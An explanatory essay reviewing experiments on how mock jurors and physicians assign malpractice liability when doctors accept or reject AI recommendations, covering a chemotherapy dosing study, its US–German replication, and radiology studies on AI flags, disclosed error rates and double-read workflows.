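*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment with about 2,000 US adults, matched to the population by age, race and sex. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A fully approved system called Oncology-AI recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. In every version, the treatment harms the patient.

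Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician in similar circumstances could have made the same treatment decision. A higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story. That left 1,356, and the results held with everyone included.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
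|---|---|---|
| 900 mg (standard) | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| 4,500 mg (nonstandard) | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Each row of the table holds the decision (D) and the outcome (Y) fixed and changes only the output (A). A doctor who gave 900 mg scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose, and the gap was the same for a doctor who gave 4,500 mg. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than those who didn't, both when they followed the AI's advice and when they rejected it, so agreeing with the AI had nearly twice as large an effect on the score as giving the standard dose.

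When the AI recommended 900 mg, a doctor who accepted the advice got credit both for agreeing with the AI and for giving the standard dose, and she scored 1.90 points higher than a doctor who rejected it. When the AI recommended 4,500 mg, five times the standard dose, she had to choose between agreeing with the AI and keeping to the standard. Participants slightly preferred the doctor who accepted the advice, by 0.54 points, although on Price and colleagues' account of the law she should have been at greater risk than the doctor who rejected it.

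Most participants seem to have considered both the AI's advice and standard care, rather than splitting into two groups that each cared about only one. Two such groups should have produced two clusters of ratings when the AI recommended 4,500 mg, but the ratings clustered around one point. When the researchers asked directly, 77 per cent of participants rated both factors at or above the midpoint for importance.

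Tobia and colleagues included harm in every version because they were studying liability, and a malpractice claim requires an injury. Keeping the outcome the same also made the ratings easier to compare. If some patients had recovered, outcome bias could have raised their doctors' ratings, and the researchers could not have told how much of a difference in ratings came from the advice.

But holding the harm constant also determines whether the AI's advice was right. If the patient is harmed after the doctor accepts the advice, it was wrong for that patient, but if the harm follows a rejection, the advice seems to have been right. Participants may therefore have rated the doctor who rejected the advice lower partly because they knew the recommended dose was better, which the doctor did not know when deciding. An experiment could separate these explanations by not revealing whether the other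 dose would have worked.

### The replication in the United States and Germany

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor met the standard of care. The lay people took part in 2023, and the physicians in 2023 and 2024.

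The researchers asked participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit or, if they were physicians, as medical experts. The researchers also told them nobody disputed that the treatment had caused the harm. The ratings again ran from 1 to 7.

| Group | 900 mg, as AI advised | 900 mg, against AI advice | 4,500 mg, as AI advised | 4,500 mg, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
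| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the physicians' rating for 4,500 mg as advised as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07 on a seven-point scale.

The US pattern was the same as in 2020, but much weaker. The AI's agreement now raised ratings by 0.42 points and the standard dose by 0.29. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but these results show no such growth. The two studies used different survey companies and somewhat different instructions, though, so the drop does not prove that Americans had changed their minds. In 2020, participants had slightly preferred a doctor who accepted the nonstandard dose to one who rejected it, but now they rated the two about equally.

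German adults gave more weight to standard care than to the AI's advice. The German physicians were more lenient overall and seemed to care more about the AI's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians, like the other groups, considered both factors, but this is less certain for the physicians because whether the dose was standard made no statistically significant difference to their ratings. A rule of simply following the AI would fit their answers about as well. The physicians all worked at university hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice cases than court-appointed experts.

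In all three groups, a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give the standard 900 mg scored significantly higher than one who rejected it and gave 4,500 mg. The hospital in the story always has an AI system, so neither experiment shows whether a doctor would have scored higher without one.

### What the AI saw and the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues included a doctor who worked without AI in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Of the 1,334 US adults they recruited, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 read about one who missed a cancer on a chest image. In both stories, the patient or the family sued.

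The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions. In the first, the radiologist used no AI. In the second, the AI also missed the abnormality that the radiologist missed, and in the third, the AI found it. The last two repeated these AI results but also disclosed an error rate. Every participant then answered one question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each condition.

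| Condition | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the same abnormality in every row. Participants judged the miss significantly more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality than when there was no AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI had also missed it, they judged the radiologist only slightly less harshly than when there was no AI, and that difference could be due to chance. On these figures, using AI could hurt a radiologist's defence and did not clearly help it unless jurors also learned how often the system was wrong.

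The disclosed false discovery rate of 50 per cent means that half of the scans the AI flags are clear. The disclosed false omission rate of 1 per cent means that one in 100 of the scans it passes as clear contains an abnormality. Disclosing these figures made a large difference in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the reductions were only 6 to 7 points, which could easily be chance with fewer than 140 people in each condition.

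Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people tend to think of AI as magic that never makes mistakes, so learning that it does would make them more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with it. This fits the 50 per cent figure well but the 1 per cent figure less well, because an error rate that low could make the AI sound very reliable. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such a good system also missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

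Treating the AI's miss as evidence that a careful radiologist would have missed the bleed is risky unless the jury also knows what share of all bleeds the AI misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed. The AI flags 20 scans, of which 10 have a bleed, and passes the other 980, of which 10 also have one. Half of its flags are false, and about 1 per cent of the scans it passes contain a bleed. The AI therefore has both of the error rates in the experiment, yet it misses half of all bleeds.

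### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects how people judge her. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors need to rule out a brain bleed before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug and suffers permanent brain damage.

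Half of the participants were told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The other half were told that she first read it without the AI and concluded that there was no bleed, then read it again with the flag and reached the same conclusion. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants learned before the story that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. After the story, they said whether the radiologist had met her duty of care.

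After the single read, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) after the double read. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint, reports a p-value of 0.0002 for this difference, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The double-read figure is close to the 56.3 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, although comparisons between experiments are less reliable than comparisons within one.

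The researchers suggest that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single read as passive deference to the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* But the radiologist who read the scan only once rejected the AI's flag, so deference is an odd explanation. Participants may have given credit for looking twice. The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the first came before the flag, so it can't show which mattered. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would help separate the two.

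In the notation used earlier, the first reading is close to D(0), the decision the radiologist would make without the output, and the second is D(1). A record of the first reading shows that she reached "no bleed" from the images and did not just dismiss another alarm from a system that often gives false ones. The record does not show how carefully she looked again after the flag. A written reason for rejecting the flag, of the kind Etkin and Joralemon recommend, could show more. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, clinicians should give a reason other than that the system produced the recommendation.

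A record of a radiologist's first reading could also count against her. Suppose she sees a bleed on the first reading, but the AI marks the scan as clear and she changes her report to agree. The record would show that she had the right answer and changed it. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that his group has found wrong AI results leading radiologists to make this kind of error. The *Nature Health* experiment tested only a radiologist who gave the same answer twice, with an AI that was right, so it is unknown how jurors would treat one who changed her mind.

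Protection from liability does not necessarily help patients. The patient in the story suffered the same brain damage whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. An independent first reading might catch more bleeds by making radiologists less dependent on the AI, but this experiment did not measure accuracy. Bernstein describes a trade-off: the second reading takes more time but reduces legal risk. A hospital that cared only about legal risk could require a hurried first reading just to create a record.

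### The cost of disagreeing

If jurors penalise radiologists for wrongly rejecting an AI's flag, radiologists have a reason to accept flags they believe are false. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this harms patients, who face unnecessary follow-up tests and the anxiety that comes with them. With a false discovery rate of 50 per cent, a radiologist who accepted every flag would wrongly report an abnormality in half of the flagged cases.

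In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about a system that detects brain bleeds, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the system. Twenty said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. These are self-reports, so they don't show how many of the system's flags the radiologists accepted for legal reasons.

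### Error or reasonable use of evidence

In these experiments, people judged the same harm or the same miss differently depending on what the AI had produced and how the doctor had reached her decision. The AI's output is part of what the doctor knew when she decided, so it bears on whether her decision was sound. People can therefore take the output into account without confusing it with the decision and misplacing responsibility. A radiologist who reports "no bleed" after an AI warning has ignored or rejected evidence that a radiologist without AI never had. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly says that a clinician's moral responsibility depends partly on whether she used the AI with enough care.

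How much the flag should count depends on how reliable it is. In the invented hospital, a scan has a 2 per cent chance of showing a bleed before the AI examines it and a 50 per cent chance if the AI flags it. Even a system with many false alarms can therefore give a radiologist a strong reason to look harder. Participants who knew only that the AI had found the bleed could reasonably expect more of the radiologist, but they had no figures for judging how much more.

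Those who learned that half the flags were false seem to have overcorrected. In the brain bleed case, 48.8 per cent of them sided with the plaintiff, no higher than the 56.3 per cent for a radiologist without AI. They judged the radiologist who used AI as if the flag gave no information, when it should have made her much more suspicious. Their judgement could still be reasonable if they thought she had looked carefully and the bleed was hard to see, but the story gave them little information about either.

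The more lenient judgments after a double read are easier to defend. The duty of care concerns how the radiologist worked, and reading a scan twice is some evidence of care even if she is wrong both times. But a juror could reason that someone who misses a visible bleed twice lacks the skill the duty requires. The better view depends on how visible the bleed was, and a real jury would hear expert testimony about that.

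In the chemotherapy experiment, a recommendation from an approved system works like a second opinion. A doctor who gives an unusual dose when the system recommends it has more reason to think the dose is appropriate than one who gives it against the system's advice, so it makes sense to rate the first doctor higher. This justification is weaker if participants were influenced mainly by learning afterwards that the AI had been right.

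### From imagined cases to real trials

Participants in all these experiments read short scenarios and answered on their own. A real jury would hear expert witnesses for each side and discuss the case before reaching a verdict, which could weaken or strengthen the effects. Except in the German samples, the participants were all lay people in the United States. Each study covered only one or two medical situations, so people might judge other decisions, such as a penicillin dose for a sore throat, differently.

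Participants also answered narrower questions than a jury would. They judged whether the doctor's decision was reasonable or whether she had met her duty of care, but did not divide blame among the doctor, the hospital and the AI's creators. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 199 US participants could assign fault to the AI system, its user, its deployer and the victim. A third of them gave the AI some of the blame. When the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, that blame often moved to the user and the victim. A doctor's share of the blame may therefore depend on who else a jury is allowed to hold responsible.

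Real cases are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor. Judges decide such claims in England, so results from mock jurors would not apply directly to them.

The patient came to harm in every version of every story, so the experiments can't show how a good outcome would change people's judgments. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a radiologist receives 100 flagged scans, 50 of them false alarms. She correctly dismisses 48 of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 2 real bleeds. Only the two patients whose bleeds she dismissed have a reason to sue, so a jury would never see the 48 cases where she was right to override the AI. To test how people judge those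 cases, researchers would need to add stories in which the radiologist dismisses the flag after the same careful reading and the patient has no bleed.
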